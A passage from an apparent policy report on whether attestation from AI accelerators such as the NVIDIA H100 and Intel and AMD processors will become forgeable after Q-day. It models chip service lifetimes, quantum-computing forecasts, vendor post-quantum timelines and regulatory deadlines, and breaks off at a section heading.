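Around the end of June 2026, Arthur Savage, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reviewed what the three main vendors had announced. In *Q-Day survival guide*, Savage found no public NVIDIA timeline for moving confidential computing to post-quantum cryptography. NVIDIA does not seem to have published one by early December, although it may have given customers one privately.

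NVIDIA's cuPQC library uses the GPU's ordinary cores to run post-quantum algorithms quickly for other applications, but it does not upgrade the cryptography of the GPU's own boot ROM or identity key. NVIDIA's documentation for its newer network chips, the ConnectX-9 and the NVLink 6 switch, describes their attestation as using SPDM 1.1. SPDM gained post-quantum signatures only in version 1.4.

According to Protiviti's *NVIDIA Architect Warns We Might Need to Rip and Replace Hardware*, Thorsten Stremlau said on a podcast that full readiness will require new hardware, not just firmware updates in the field. Stremlau is an NVIDIA architect and co-chairs the Trusted Computing Group's marketing work group. His view is stricter than the group's "PQC-upgradable" label implies, but he was discussing TPMs and other roots of trust in general, not any NVIDIA product.

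AMD has post-quantum secure boot on some of its programmable logic chips, but Savage found no public timeline for moving the roots of trust in its processors to post-quantum cryptography.

Intel has said the most about its post-quantum plans. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) promises post-quantum algorithms "across the full stack" on all new platforms by 2030. It describes the signing of processor firmware as nearly complete and the move to new signature and key-exchange standards as still in progress. TDX attestation is presumably among the unfinished work. Intel also says it is adding post-quantum algorithms to SPDM. Savage reports that an Intel keynote gave an earlier date, 2029, for all Intel products, but found no separate timeline for the root of trust. Both dates apply to new products, so a server bought in 2028 could still have a P-256 attestation key.

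AMD's and Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA, but both companies derive them from fused secrets, so new firmware might be able to derive ML-DSA keys from the same secrets. Only AMD and Intel know whether their security processors have the memory and code to do this, so owners would need to ask them. Savage gives the use of ECDSA as one reason that owners must replace all current confidential-computing hardware within two to four years, but that conclusion goes further than the evidence.

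### Questions for a vendor

A buyer or regulator can learn most of what matters from five questions about each model of chip:

1. Which signature algorithms does the boot ROM accept, and can anyone change the algorithm or the trusted key after sale?
2. Do the fuses hold a random device secret that is separate from any private key, and does the vendor keep a copy?
3. Does the ROM measure the first mutable firmware and block access to the device secret before that firmware starts?
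4. When will the vendor release firmware that signs reports with ML-DSA, and when will it certify the new keys?
5. Which recovery and debugging modes still work on chips already sold?

The first answer shows whether attackers will be able to forge firmware after Q-day. The second and third show whether a chip can have a post-quantum key that forged firmware cannot extract. A vendor with a copy of the device secret could also authenticate new keys after Q-day, but a federal agency might hesitate to rely on this because Vought advises against symmetric-key protocols.

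The vendor's answers are still unverified claims. A regulator could ask an independent laboratory to check these claims against the ROM's source code under a confidentiality agreement. If a vendor refuses to answer, the buyer should record the field as unknown and plan as if the chip has a classical signature check that nobody can change.

### Whether inventories help attackers

In *Your CBOM Is a Target List With a Long Half-Life*, Ivezic (2026) warns that an inventory ranks an organisation's weakest cryptography and stays useful to attackers for years. This applies especially to accelerators, because an operator can fix a weak web server within days of a leak, but an entry for a fused P-384 key stays accurate for as long as the chip is in service.

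The risk depends on which facts leak. Facts about a chip's design give a capable attacker little help, because NVIDIA's public driver code already points to P-384, and a government can buy an H100 and study it. Keeping the ROM's algorithm secret mainly inconveniences customers and regulators. Facts about a particular fleet are more dangerous, because a list of which servers run old firmware, have an open recovery mode or missed enrolment would show an attacker where to start.

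Vendors can publish a cryptography bill of materials (CBOM) for each chip design while operators restrict access to their fleet inventories. CycloneDX supports this split because a CBOM can be a separate file with its own access rules. A software bill of materials (SBOM) can refer to that file by address and hash, and an authorised reader can use the hash to check that nobody has altered the file. Operators can also record hashes of public keys, which identify the chips without giving an attacker public keys to try to break.

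Keeping the design secret offers even less protection when the owner is the adversary, because the regulator may then be the only party that does not know what the hardware will accept.

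## How long AI accelerators stay in service

A fused key or a fixed signature check matters only while somebody runs the chip. No owner publishes how long its accelerators run before it scraps them, and the available figures describe four different lifetimes. The accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. The economic life ends when the chip no longer earns enough to be worth running, and the physical life ends when it fails beyond repair. The vendor support life ends when the manufacturer stops issuing updates. Post-quantum repairs depend on vendor support, because until Q-day only NVIDIA can sign new firmware for an H100. A chip can keep working after both its accounting life and its support life have ended.

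### Accounting life

Most companies spread the cost of a server evenly over the years they expect to use it. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Rajgopal gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over a four-year life or $5,000 a year over eight years. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits even when the hardware and its use stay the same.

Large owners have mostly lengthened their estimates since 2022:

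| Company | Assumed life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Up from 5 to 6 in 2024, back to 5 for some in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Up from 4 in 2022, in three steps |
| CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 |

Microsoft and Alphabet still assumed a useful life of six years in June 2026, according to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, a Chinese financial news article. Amazon is the only one of the five to have gone back to a shorter estimate. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a collection of wording from the company's filings, dates the cut to 1 January 2025. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. It blamed the faster pace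 of technology, particularly in AI, in a statement quoted by the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta lengthened its estimate at the same time, which reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs. Calcalist reports that Meta now assumes seven years for some servers that do not run AI.

The investor Michael Burry thinks these lives are too long, and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates of useful life are unreasonable. Cooper's main complaint is that US accounting rules do not require companies to give different components of their equipment separate lives. A single figure can therefore cover GPUs, ordinary servers and network switches, so it is weak evidence of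 how long GPUs last. The figure also does not show when a server will be removed, because its owner can keep using it after its value in the accounts reaches zero.

### Economic life

The lowest estimates are usually about economic life. Fortune (2026) reports Brightman's conclusion that AI hardware loses its value over about three years. By this definition, a chip is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price.

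That test is sensible for deciding whether to buy another H100. An owner has already spent the money, and will keep the chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run, unless a newer chip could make better use of the space and power.

An AI chip can still rent for more than it costs to run years after its rental price has started to fall. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), Zeoli reports that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in mid-2023 and $2.75 in September 2026. Amazon first offered the older A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data centre. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

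If the A100's rent keeps falling by 18% a year from about $1.25, it will reach the running cost after

ln(0.40 / 1.25) / ln(0.82) ≈ 5.7 years,

or in about 2032, when the oldest A100s will be twelve. Rents do not fall smoothly, though. One-year H100 contracts dropped to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and were back at $2.35 by the following March, because demand had outrun supply.

Cloud companies have retired older GPUs well before twelve years. By Zeoli's count, Google and Microsoft retired the K80 from their clouds about seven years after its launch, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and Google retired the P100 after nine, none of them because the chips had stopped working. These ages are measured from each design's launch, so a V100 that Microsoft bought two years after launch would have been only six at retirement. However, a chip may stay in use after it leaves the cloud, because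 the owner can sell it or move it to internal work.

Rajgopal describes the resale market for AI chips as thin, with prices that swing with shortages and gluts. An owner who cannot get a good price has more reason to keep an old chip running.

### Physical life

The often-cited H100 failure rate of 9% a year counts interruptions, not dead chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 419 unplanned stoppages, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. That is about nine GPU-related stoppages a year for every hundred chips. *AIReSim* (2026) reports 466 failures for the same run, but that total includes planned interruptions.

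Many chips go back into service after such a stoppage. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that need only a restart from those that need a hardware reset, repair or replacement. A restart on the same hardware resolved 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs, but only 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. The remaining 77% of failures at ByteDance include some that needed only a hardware reset, so neither study gives the share of chips that failed permanently.

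Replacement counts are more relevant here. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because the chips would not start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults the chips could not work around. Zeoli converts these counts to annual rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. At those rates, more than 90% of the chips would still work after ten years.

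This may be optimistic for two reasons. Six replacements is a small sample, and with only two H100s, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta may also be unusually reliable. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,693 GPUs on Delta and two other supercomputers. One of the others, Polaris, had uncorrectable memory errors about 2,500 times as often as Delta. Even so, fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs on each machine had such an error during the study, which covered about a year or less at each site.

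*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw much higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, at 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. These rates probably cover whole servers, including cables, fans and power supplies, and a repaired server returns to service with most of its original GPUs.

The worst well-documented case of early GPU failure is Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on this figure when it assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. But Titan's GPUs had manufacturing problems that required three rounds of rework, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. Titan is therefore a poor basis for estimating average lifetimes, though it does show that a bad batch can fail early.

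Evidence on old chips is more encouraging. Summit, which replaced the Titan supercomputer, ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had an uncorrectable memory error, according to Zeoli. The head of Alphabet's AI infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used, and NVIDIA's finance chief has said much the same of the A100. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but the cloud retirement dates are consistent with their statements. The opposing claim, that GPUs last one to three years under heavy use, originated in a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect.

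### Vendor support life

NVIDIA does not seem to have published an end date for H100 firmware updates, so its treatment of the V100 is the best available guide. In August 2025, when the V100's generation, Volta, was eight years old, NVIDIA dropped it from version 13.0 of CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its GPUs. Older versions of CUDA still work on the V100. NVIDIA normally maintains its long-term driver series for three years, so driver fixes for Volta should continue until about 2028.

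On the same schedule, new CUDA versions would stop supporting the H100's generation in about 2030, and driver fixes would end in about 2033. The driver includes the GSP's firmware, which could therefore receive updates as late as 2033. Firmware for the FSP and the external controller comes in separate packages, often through the server's manufacturer, which may stop releasing updates earlier.

Software support for a chip runs from the launch of its design, even though the chip only starts to wear once it is installed. NVIDIA was still selling H100s and the closely related H200s in late 2025. A buyer who installed one then would have about five years before CUDA support ends, compared with eight for a buyer at launch.

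A chip can still train models long after its support ends, but by then nobody will repair its cryptography. A single update that adds ML-DSA would be enough if NVIDIA released it in time. However, attestation also needs NVIDIA to keep running its revocation and reference-value services, and an enrolled chip may need new certificates.

### What lengthens and shortens service

Shortages keep old chips in service. When H100 rental prices recovered in early 2026, on-demand capacity sold out, and CoreWeave reported rising prices even for A100s. Electricity is scarce too, so owners can add new chips and keep the old ones only if they can get more power. Owners whose data centres are full have to remove old chips to install new ones.

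Newer AI chips do much more computing with the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. By its figures, NVIDIA's B200 provides about 2.7 times as much computing power per watt as the A100.

Yet the gain may not justify the cost of the new chip. At the September 2026 spot price, an H100 brings in about $3.90 an hour for each kilowatt it can draw, and an A100 at the middle of its range brings in about $3.25. Replacing a kilowatt of A100s with H100s at $25,000 each would cost about $36,000 and add at most $6,000 a year in rental income, so it would pay off in about six years. Replacement makes more financial sense with newer chips, although Rajgopal notes that they may also need new buildings, power equipment and cooling.

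Old AI chips are usually used for inference, or running a trained model, because the work can be divided among smaller groups of chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. But new chips are improving fastest at inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

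Export controls keep chips in service longer in China, where owners cannot freely buy replacements. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.7 million A800, H800 and H20 GPUs sold between late 2022 and late 2025. NVIDIA designed these models to comply with US export rules. They may be among the last of their generation to leave service, and their owners may be among the least willing to enrol them with NVIDIA.

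### A simple survival model

A simple model can turn these lifetimes into a number of working chips. Suppose that half of all chips leave service within *L* years of being sold. The share still working at age *a* is then

*p*(*a*) = 0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*a* / *L*)³.

This is a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to model equipment that wears out. Raising *a* / *L* to the third power means that few chips leave service in the early years and most leave around the median age. With a median of seven years, 95% are still in service after three years, 50% after seven and 13% after ten.

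The short case uses a median of four years, slightly above the critics' three, because owners keep running chips that have lost most of their value. The middle case uses seven years, which fits the cloud retirements and allows for some resale. The long case uses ten years, assuming that shortages continue and that rents stay above running costs for about as long as the A100 calculation suggests.

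The model also needs sales by year:

| Year | Chips sold (millions) | Computing power sold (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| 2026 | 16 | 36 |
| Total | 38 | 57 |

The figures up to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which leave out Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete, so the 2025 row uses Epoch AI's separate estimate that new computing power grew 2.7-fold that year, with a matching guess for the number of chips. The 2026 row is an extrapolation that assumes sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold, Epoch AI's recent trend, and that the average chip had the computing power of 2.2 H100s.

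Let *n*(*y*) be the number of chips sold in year *y*. Treating each year's chips as if they all went into service on 31 December, the share still working at the end of year *t* is

*U*(*t*) = [sum of *n*(*y*) × *p*(*t* − *y*) for 2022 to 2026] / [sum of *n*(*y*) for 2022 to 2026].

For example, in the middle case, 65% of the 2026 chips (10.3 million) still work at the end of 2032, when they are six years old. So do half of the 2025 chips (5.3 million), 36% of the 2024 chips (3 million) and 0.6 million older chips. In total, about 19 million of the 38 million chips still work, or 50%.

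The share of total computing power uses a different denominator. If *c*(*y*) is the computing power sold in year *y*, the share is

*C*(*t*) = [sum of *c*(*y*) × *p*(*t* − *y*) for 2022 to 2026] / [sum of *c*(*y*) × *p*(*t* − *y*) for 2022 to *t*].

The lower sum includes everything sold after 2026, so the result depends on future growth. If sales grew 2.5-fold every year, the computing power sold in 2035 would be almost 4,000 times that sold in 2026, which is hard to believe. The table uses 1.5-fold annual growth instead.

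| Median lifetime | Units working, 2029 | Units working, 2032 | Units working, 2035 | Share of computing power, 2029 | Share of computing power, 2032 | Share of computing power, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 4 years | 51% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 12% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Middle, 7 years | 86% | 50% | 15% | 17% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Long, 10 years | 95% | 78% | 50% | 18% | 4% | 0.8% |

The unit shares depend mostly on the median lifetime, which is also the least certain input. The guess for 2026 sales hardly matters. If manufacturers sold 12 million chips that year instead of 16 million, the middle result for 2032 would fall only from 50% to 49%.

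The shares of computing power depend more on sales growth. In the middle case, today's chips would provide 14% of the world's computing power in 2032 if sales stopped growing after 2026, 3% with 1.5-fold growth and 0.2% with 2.5-fold growth.

### Why the two answers differ

In the middle case, 19 million chips, half of those sold through 2026, still work in 2032. They supply only about 3% of the world's computing power because the total has grown about twentyfold by then.

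A regulator that wants to know what share of the world's AI capacity has weak attestation should use the second figure. That share falls quickly as new chips arrive, provided they have post-quantum roots of trust. A manufacturer planning how many keys to enrol needs the first figure, because an old chip takes as much work to enrol as a new one.

A small share can still be a lot of computing power. The 19 million surviving chips would have the computing power of about 32 million H100s, or about one and a half times that of all the accelerators sold from 2022 to 2025. If training a dangerous model takes a fixed amount of computing power, old chips can remain a risk even when newer ones outnumber them. Better algorithms would increase that risk by reducing the amount needed.

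The H100 and H200 are older than the average chip in the model, so they leave service sooner. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 4.3 million sold by late 2025. In the middle case, about 3.3 million still work at the end of 2029, 1.5 million at the end of 2032 and 300,000 at the end of 2035. If NVIDIA supports them for as long as it is supporting the V100, about a million will still be working when driver fixes end in 2033.

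## Whether attestation from today's chips has an expiry date

In 2033 a regulator may still be applying a rule from 2027 that accepts attestation reports from H100s as proof of what the chips run. The argument that such a rule has an expiry date has five premises:

1. The reports depend on signatures and signature checks that nobody can replace in the chip.
2. Those signatures will become forgeable.
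3. Somebody with a reason to deceive the verifier will have access to the machine that forges them, or to the keys it recovers.
4. The chips will still matter at that time.
5. Nobody will have enrolled new keys for the chips by then, or found other evidence to use instead.

If all five conditions hold, a valid attestation report will stop being evidence on some date. Forgery is very likely in the long run, though nobody knows when it will happen. That the chips won't get new keys is only a prediction about what vendors and operators will choose to do.

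### Whether the signatures can be replaced

A vendor could argue that new firmware might let H100s, AMD processors and Intel processors sign with ML-DSA, even though the H100's P-384 key is permanent.

But the boot ROM would still accept forged firmware, which could use or copy the new key unless the ROM had tied that key to the genuine firmware's hash. In its press release of 2 December, NSA (2026) warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and tells operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

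The premise therefore holds for an owner who can write to the flash, though an update could still stop an outsider who never touches the board.

### Forecasts of Q-day

The best-known survey of expert opinion is the one Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. In 2024, 32 experts gave an average chance of 19% to 34% that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist by 2034. The average is a range because each expert chose a band of probabilities. Quantum computers should be able to break P-384 keys somewhat sooner than RSA-2048.

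Most of those answers are now out of date because the estimated size of the quantum computer needed has fallen so fast. The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer* puts the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 at 20 million physical qubits in 2019, under a million in May 2025 and under 100,000 in February 2026. By October the estimate was 22,593 cat qubits (Ivezic 2026, *Alice & Bob*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in the spring that hardware experts now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029 (Ivezic 2026, *Aaronson Warns*).

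Savage overstates the agreement in saying that most estimates put Q-day at or before 2030. A G7 working group on cybersecurity, which Savage also cites, recommended in June 2026 that the most sensitive financial systems migrate by 2030–2032 and kept 2035 as the final date for the rest.

A company's migration deadline is the date by which it wants to be safe, and a cautious company sets it well before an attack becomes likely. People often cite these deadlines as forecasts too, but they don't show when a company expects Q-day. Google plans to finish its migration by 2029. Cloudflare (2026), a large web delivery network, had the same target until 3 December, when it moved the date to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Google could think Q-day will most probably come in 2035 and still choose 2029 if it is unwilling to accept even a 10% risk.

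Some researchers expect much slower progress, or none. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for years that noise will keep large quantum computers from ever working. Peter Gutmann, who doubted in 2017 that SHA-1 collisions affected TPMs, is also skeptical of quantum factoring. In 2025 he and Stephan Neuhaus reproduced the published records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog, to show that the experimenters had picked numbers that were easy to factor.

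There are also engineering reasons for doubt. Craig Gidney, who wrote the 2025 estimate, sees no way to reduce it another tenfold without different assumptions about the hardware. The Quantum Insider says that nobody has yet kept hundreds of thousands of qubits error-free for minutes or days while decoding their measurements in real time. The design by Luo and colleagues needs 1,973 logical qubits to break a P-384 key. Quantinuum's Helios processor has 48, and they are not reliable enough for this work.

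Quantum factoring records are unimpressive, but they are a poor measure of progress. A machine needs working error correction before it can factor even small numbers without tricks, and once it has that, much larger numbers may follow quickly. Physics World reports that Google's researchers also warn against expecting gradual, predictable progress, because the field advances by overcoming barriers to scaling. The lack of impressive demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that Q-day is far away, and it does not support a date of 2029 either.

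The first quantum computer able to break an elliptic-curve key may also be too slow to matter for AI chips. Physics World reports that a 10,000-qubit atomic machine would need three years to break one 256-bit key. By the rule that time grows with the cube of key length, a P-384 key would take about ten years on a somewhat larger machine. Q-day might therefore be announced years before any machine could break an H100's key.

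### A possible attack without a quantum computer

The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in late 2026 could bring the expiry date forward for some chips. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, repeats speculation that a new algorithm for ordinary computers breaks an *N*-bit elliptic-curve key in about 2^(*N*/3) steps instead of 2^(*N*/2). If so, the work for a 256-bit key falls from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. Cook roughly estimates the cost at $10 million to $1 billion, with a middle estimate of $100 million. A P-384 key would still take 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach.

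An attack at that price would not be worthwhile against most targets, but it would be against Intel's root key for TDX attestation, which uses P-256. Whoever recovered that key could forge credentials for any number of nonexistent Intel processors after a single payment of perhaps $100 million, which a government could afford. An H100's own report would remain sound, but a verifier could no longer trust the report from the Intel processor beside it.

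The claim that AI has cracked modern encryption is still a rumour. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who see no evidence for it. Valsorda, however, thinks that 256-bit curves are weakened, and treats P-384 and RSA only as stopgaps because attacks tend to improve.

### Who gets to use the machine

Faking reports from GPUs might be a low priority for the first owners of a code-breaking quantum computer, who will have many other uses for it. An intelligence agency with a slow atomic machine that breaks about ten P-384 keys a year would probably start with military and diplomatic targets. A company that rents out its machine could refuse to run Shor's algorithm for strangers.

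It would also be one of the least demanding jobs on the list, since a single issuing key supports any number of forgeries. It would be unusually hard to detect, too. Emptying a cryptocurrency wallet leaves a public record and a victim who notices the loss, whereas a forged report looks to the regulator like the genuine one it expected.

How soon after Q-day an adversary could forge attestations depends on who the adversary is. In a treaty between states with their own quantum programmes, a state that wants to hide a training run may own a quantum computer, so the delay could be close to zero. A start-up hiding from its national regulator might wait many years until access to one is cheap, or until somebody sells it a stolen key.

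### Mosca's inequality for signatures

The H100 could still matter by then, even if old chips supply only a small share of the world's computing power. That share could be enough to train a dangerous model, and a customer who uploads a secret model to one old GPU cares only about that GPU. Vendors are also still selling chips with the same weakness.

Mosca proposed a simple test for encrypted data. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the years until Q-day. If

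*x* + *y* > *z*,

somebody will be able to read data that still needs protection.

For signatures, the chip's working life can take the place of the secrecy period. Let *s* be the years a chip stays in service after sale, and *m* the years until vendors stop selling chips with RSA or elliptic-curve roots of trust. Vulnerable chips remain in service until *m* + *s* years from now. If

*m* + *s* > *z*,

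some of them will still be producing reports after Q-day.

Intel has promised post-quantum algorithms on new platforms by 2030, but NVIDIA has given no public date, so four years is an optimistic value for *m*. Adding a median service life of seven years gives 11 years, so half of the last vulnerable chips will still be working at the end of 2037.

| Median service life | Half of the chips bought now still work in | Half of the chips bought at the end of 2030 still work in |
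|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2030 | 2034 |
| 7 years | 2033 | 2037 |
| 10 years | 2036 | 2040 |

If Q-day comes in 2029, it will precede every date in the table. If it comes in 2035, most chips in use today will be out of service unless they last ten years, but chips sold in 2030 will be midway through their working lives. A regulator worried about long-lived vulnerable hardware should therefore care more about purchases in the next four years than about the H100s already installed.

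Enrolment removes service life from the comparison, because a chip enrolled before Q-day keeps its new key. If *e* is the time needed to write the firmware, install it and enrol the chips, success requires only

*e* < *z*.

If NVIDIA takes two years to release the firmware and operators take another year to install it, enrolment will end in late 2029. That leaves ample time if Q-day is in 2035, but it is too late, or nearly so, if Aaronson's hardware experts are right.

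### Whether anyone will act in time

The last premise is the easiest for people to make false. The standards and factory records needed for enrolment already exist, and the industry has years of warning, so it will probably act.

So far, though, no GPU vendor has announced an enrolment programme, and enrolling most chips is not enough. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable trust anchor is left. Suppose a regulator enrols 95% of an operator's chips and keeps accepting the old P-384 root for the rest. An attacker who breaks that root can pass off a fake chip as one of the remaining 5%. The regulator gets the benefit of enrolment only when it stops accepting old certificates, and it will be under pressure to delay that step because working chips that have not been enrolled will fail verification.

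As things stand in December 2026, then, attestation from these chips does expire, although enrolment could still postpone the date for many customers.

### Technical, epistemic and administrative expiry

"Expiry" can refer to three dates, which can come in any order. The technical date is when a particular adversary can first forge a report that the verifier would accept. The epistemic date is when the verifier can no longer rule out forgery with the confidence its decision requires. The administrative date is when the rules no longer permit the algorithm.

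The technical and epistemic dates differ because the first user of an attack may say nothing. Savage says of digital forgery that "we won't know when this begins". In the 1970s, for example, IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept it secret until academics rediscovered it in the late 1980s.

Elliptic curves may be another case. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the AI companies have found an attack the NSA already knew. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and kept P-384. It may have done so because it knew of the rumoured attack, or because it wanted one curve with a generous margin for all its secrets, so the evidence is thin. If Wang is right, verifiers have for eleven years accepted P-256 signatures that at least one government could forge at some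 expense.

A verifier can also lose confidence in attestation when nobody is able to forge it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US government has announced weaknesses in deployed encryption without saying which algorithms they affect, while the experts who could explain stay quiet. A treaty partner that relies on Intel's P-256 keys cannot find out whether those keys are affected. If it needs near certainty, it can already no longer rely on attestation signed with them.

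### How confidence falls with the chance of a secret break

A simple calculation shows how quickly doubt can build up. Let *h* be the chance, each year, that somebody secretly breaks a manufacturer's issuing key. The chance that this has happened within *t* years is

*B* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

Let *a* be the chance that the chip's owner can then use the broken key, and *d* the chance that the owner would cheat if it could. An owner who cannot forge has to run approved firmware to pass, so the report is false only if all three things are true. The verifier's confidence in a valid report is

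1 − (*d* × *a* × *B*).

If *d* and *a* are both 50% and *h* is 4%, then after six years, at the end of 2032, *B* is 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 21.7%. Confidence is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.217), or 94.6%.

| Yearly chance of a secret break | End of 2029 | End of 2032 | End of 2035 | Confidence falls below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 95.8% | End of 2037 |
| 4% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% | Mid-2032 |
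| 20% | 87.8% | 81.6% | 78.4% | End of 2027 |

The yearly chances come from the forecasts. Spreading the 2024 survey's 19–34% evenly over ten years gives 2–4% a year, and a 50% chance of Q-day by the end of 2029 gives about 20% a year. Using these figures here is pessimistic in one respect, because some of those first breaks would be public, and the verifier would then know to stop accepting the reports.

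For a verifier that wants 95% confidence, the choice of forecast moves the epistemic date by ten years. The adversary also matters, because if the owner is a government with a quantum programme, *a* might be 90%, which would lower the 94.6% in the table to 90.2%.

If a data centre's owner has the issuing key, all of the data centre's reports may be false, so 10,000 valid reports are hardly better evidence than one. Extra reports count for more if the verifier has a frozen list of genuine chips.

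### Official dates

US rules set several administrative dates. According to *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), the NSA's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, applies to national security systems, which include most systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Equipment that cannot support them must be phased out by the end of 2030.

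The White House order of 22 June 2026 requires civilian agencies' most valuable systems to have post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Vought asks agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030. NIST's draft transition plan, IR 8547, disallows all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

None of these dates binds a private data centre or a foreign government, but they could affect both indirectly. If an export licence requires attestation with "NIST-approved" signatures, an unenrolled H100 will be unable to meet that condition from 2036, even if the licence's drafters never considered this.

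An administrative date can be too lax or too strict. If Q-day comes in 2030, a rule tied to NIST's plan would accept forgeable reports for five more years. A rule tied to CNSA 2.0 might reject sound hardware, because AMD's and Intel's confidential-computing processors protect memory integrity with AES-128, and CNSA 2.0 allows only AES-256. Savage calls such mismatches "not vulnerabilities, just not compliant".

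### The claim that current hardware must go within two to four years

Savage told confidential-computing developers in mid-2026 that all current confidential-computing hardware must be replaced within two to four years (mid-2028 to mid-2030). Savage gave three reasons: software and firmware updates cannot change some of the cryptography, TPMs have endorsement keys and certificates burned in, and AMD's and Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA.

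The claim is close to the official position for national security systems, since the phase-out at the end of 2030 was four and a half years away when the claim was made. The deadline for civilian agencies' signatures is the end of 2031, and it covers only their most valuable systems. Private owners have no such deadline, so for them the claim holds only if Q-day arrives by about 2030.

At least some of this hardware would remain useful even if Q-day came early. New firmware may be able to give AMD's and Intel's processors ML-DSA keys, and an operator can sometimes replace a TPM without replacing the server. A GPU whose attestation reports can no longer be trusted still trains models as fast as before, so its owner can use it for work that needs no attestation, such as running the company's own models in its own building.

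A more practical problem with the timetable is that there are no suitable replacement chips to buy. An operator that replaced its H100s in 2028 might get chips that also have P-384 identities, and then have to replace those too. Savage expects shortages, higher prices and delays that could run past Q-day.

The claim is strongest for a regulator that must verify an owner it distrusts. That regulator needs chips whose boot ROM checks a post-quantum signature, which an update can't provide. It is reasonable to want such chips within four years, but the regulator should first find out whether anyone will sell them.

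### Physical attacks came first

Attestation from some hardware has already passed its technical expiry date, because attackers can forge reports without a quantum computer. In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks that used an inexpensive circuit board fitted between a server's processor and its memory modules. By recording or redirecting the encrypted traffic, they extracted secrets from the protected environment. In some cases they recovered Intel attestation keys and used them to sign false reports that passed verification. One attack worked on DDR5 memory, the type in a DGX H100 server, with less than about $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with this kind of physical access.

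These attacks do not directly apply to the H100's identity key, which is stored in fuses inside the GPU. But the GPU's confidential mode relies on the processor beside it, and anyone who can forge the processor's report can mislead a customer about where the data is going.

The attack has to be repeated on every server, which protects a cloud customer as long as the provider keeps strangers away from its machines. It gives a regulator little protection against the provider itself. With $1,000 and enough time, an owner can already forge attestation from one Intel server, and a quantum computer may make the same forgery possible across whole fleets in the 2030s.

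## Options for chips whose attestation can be forged

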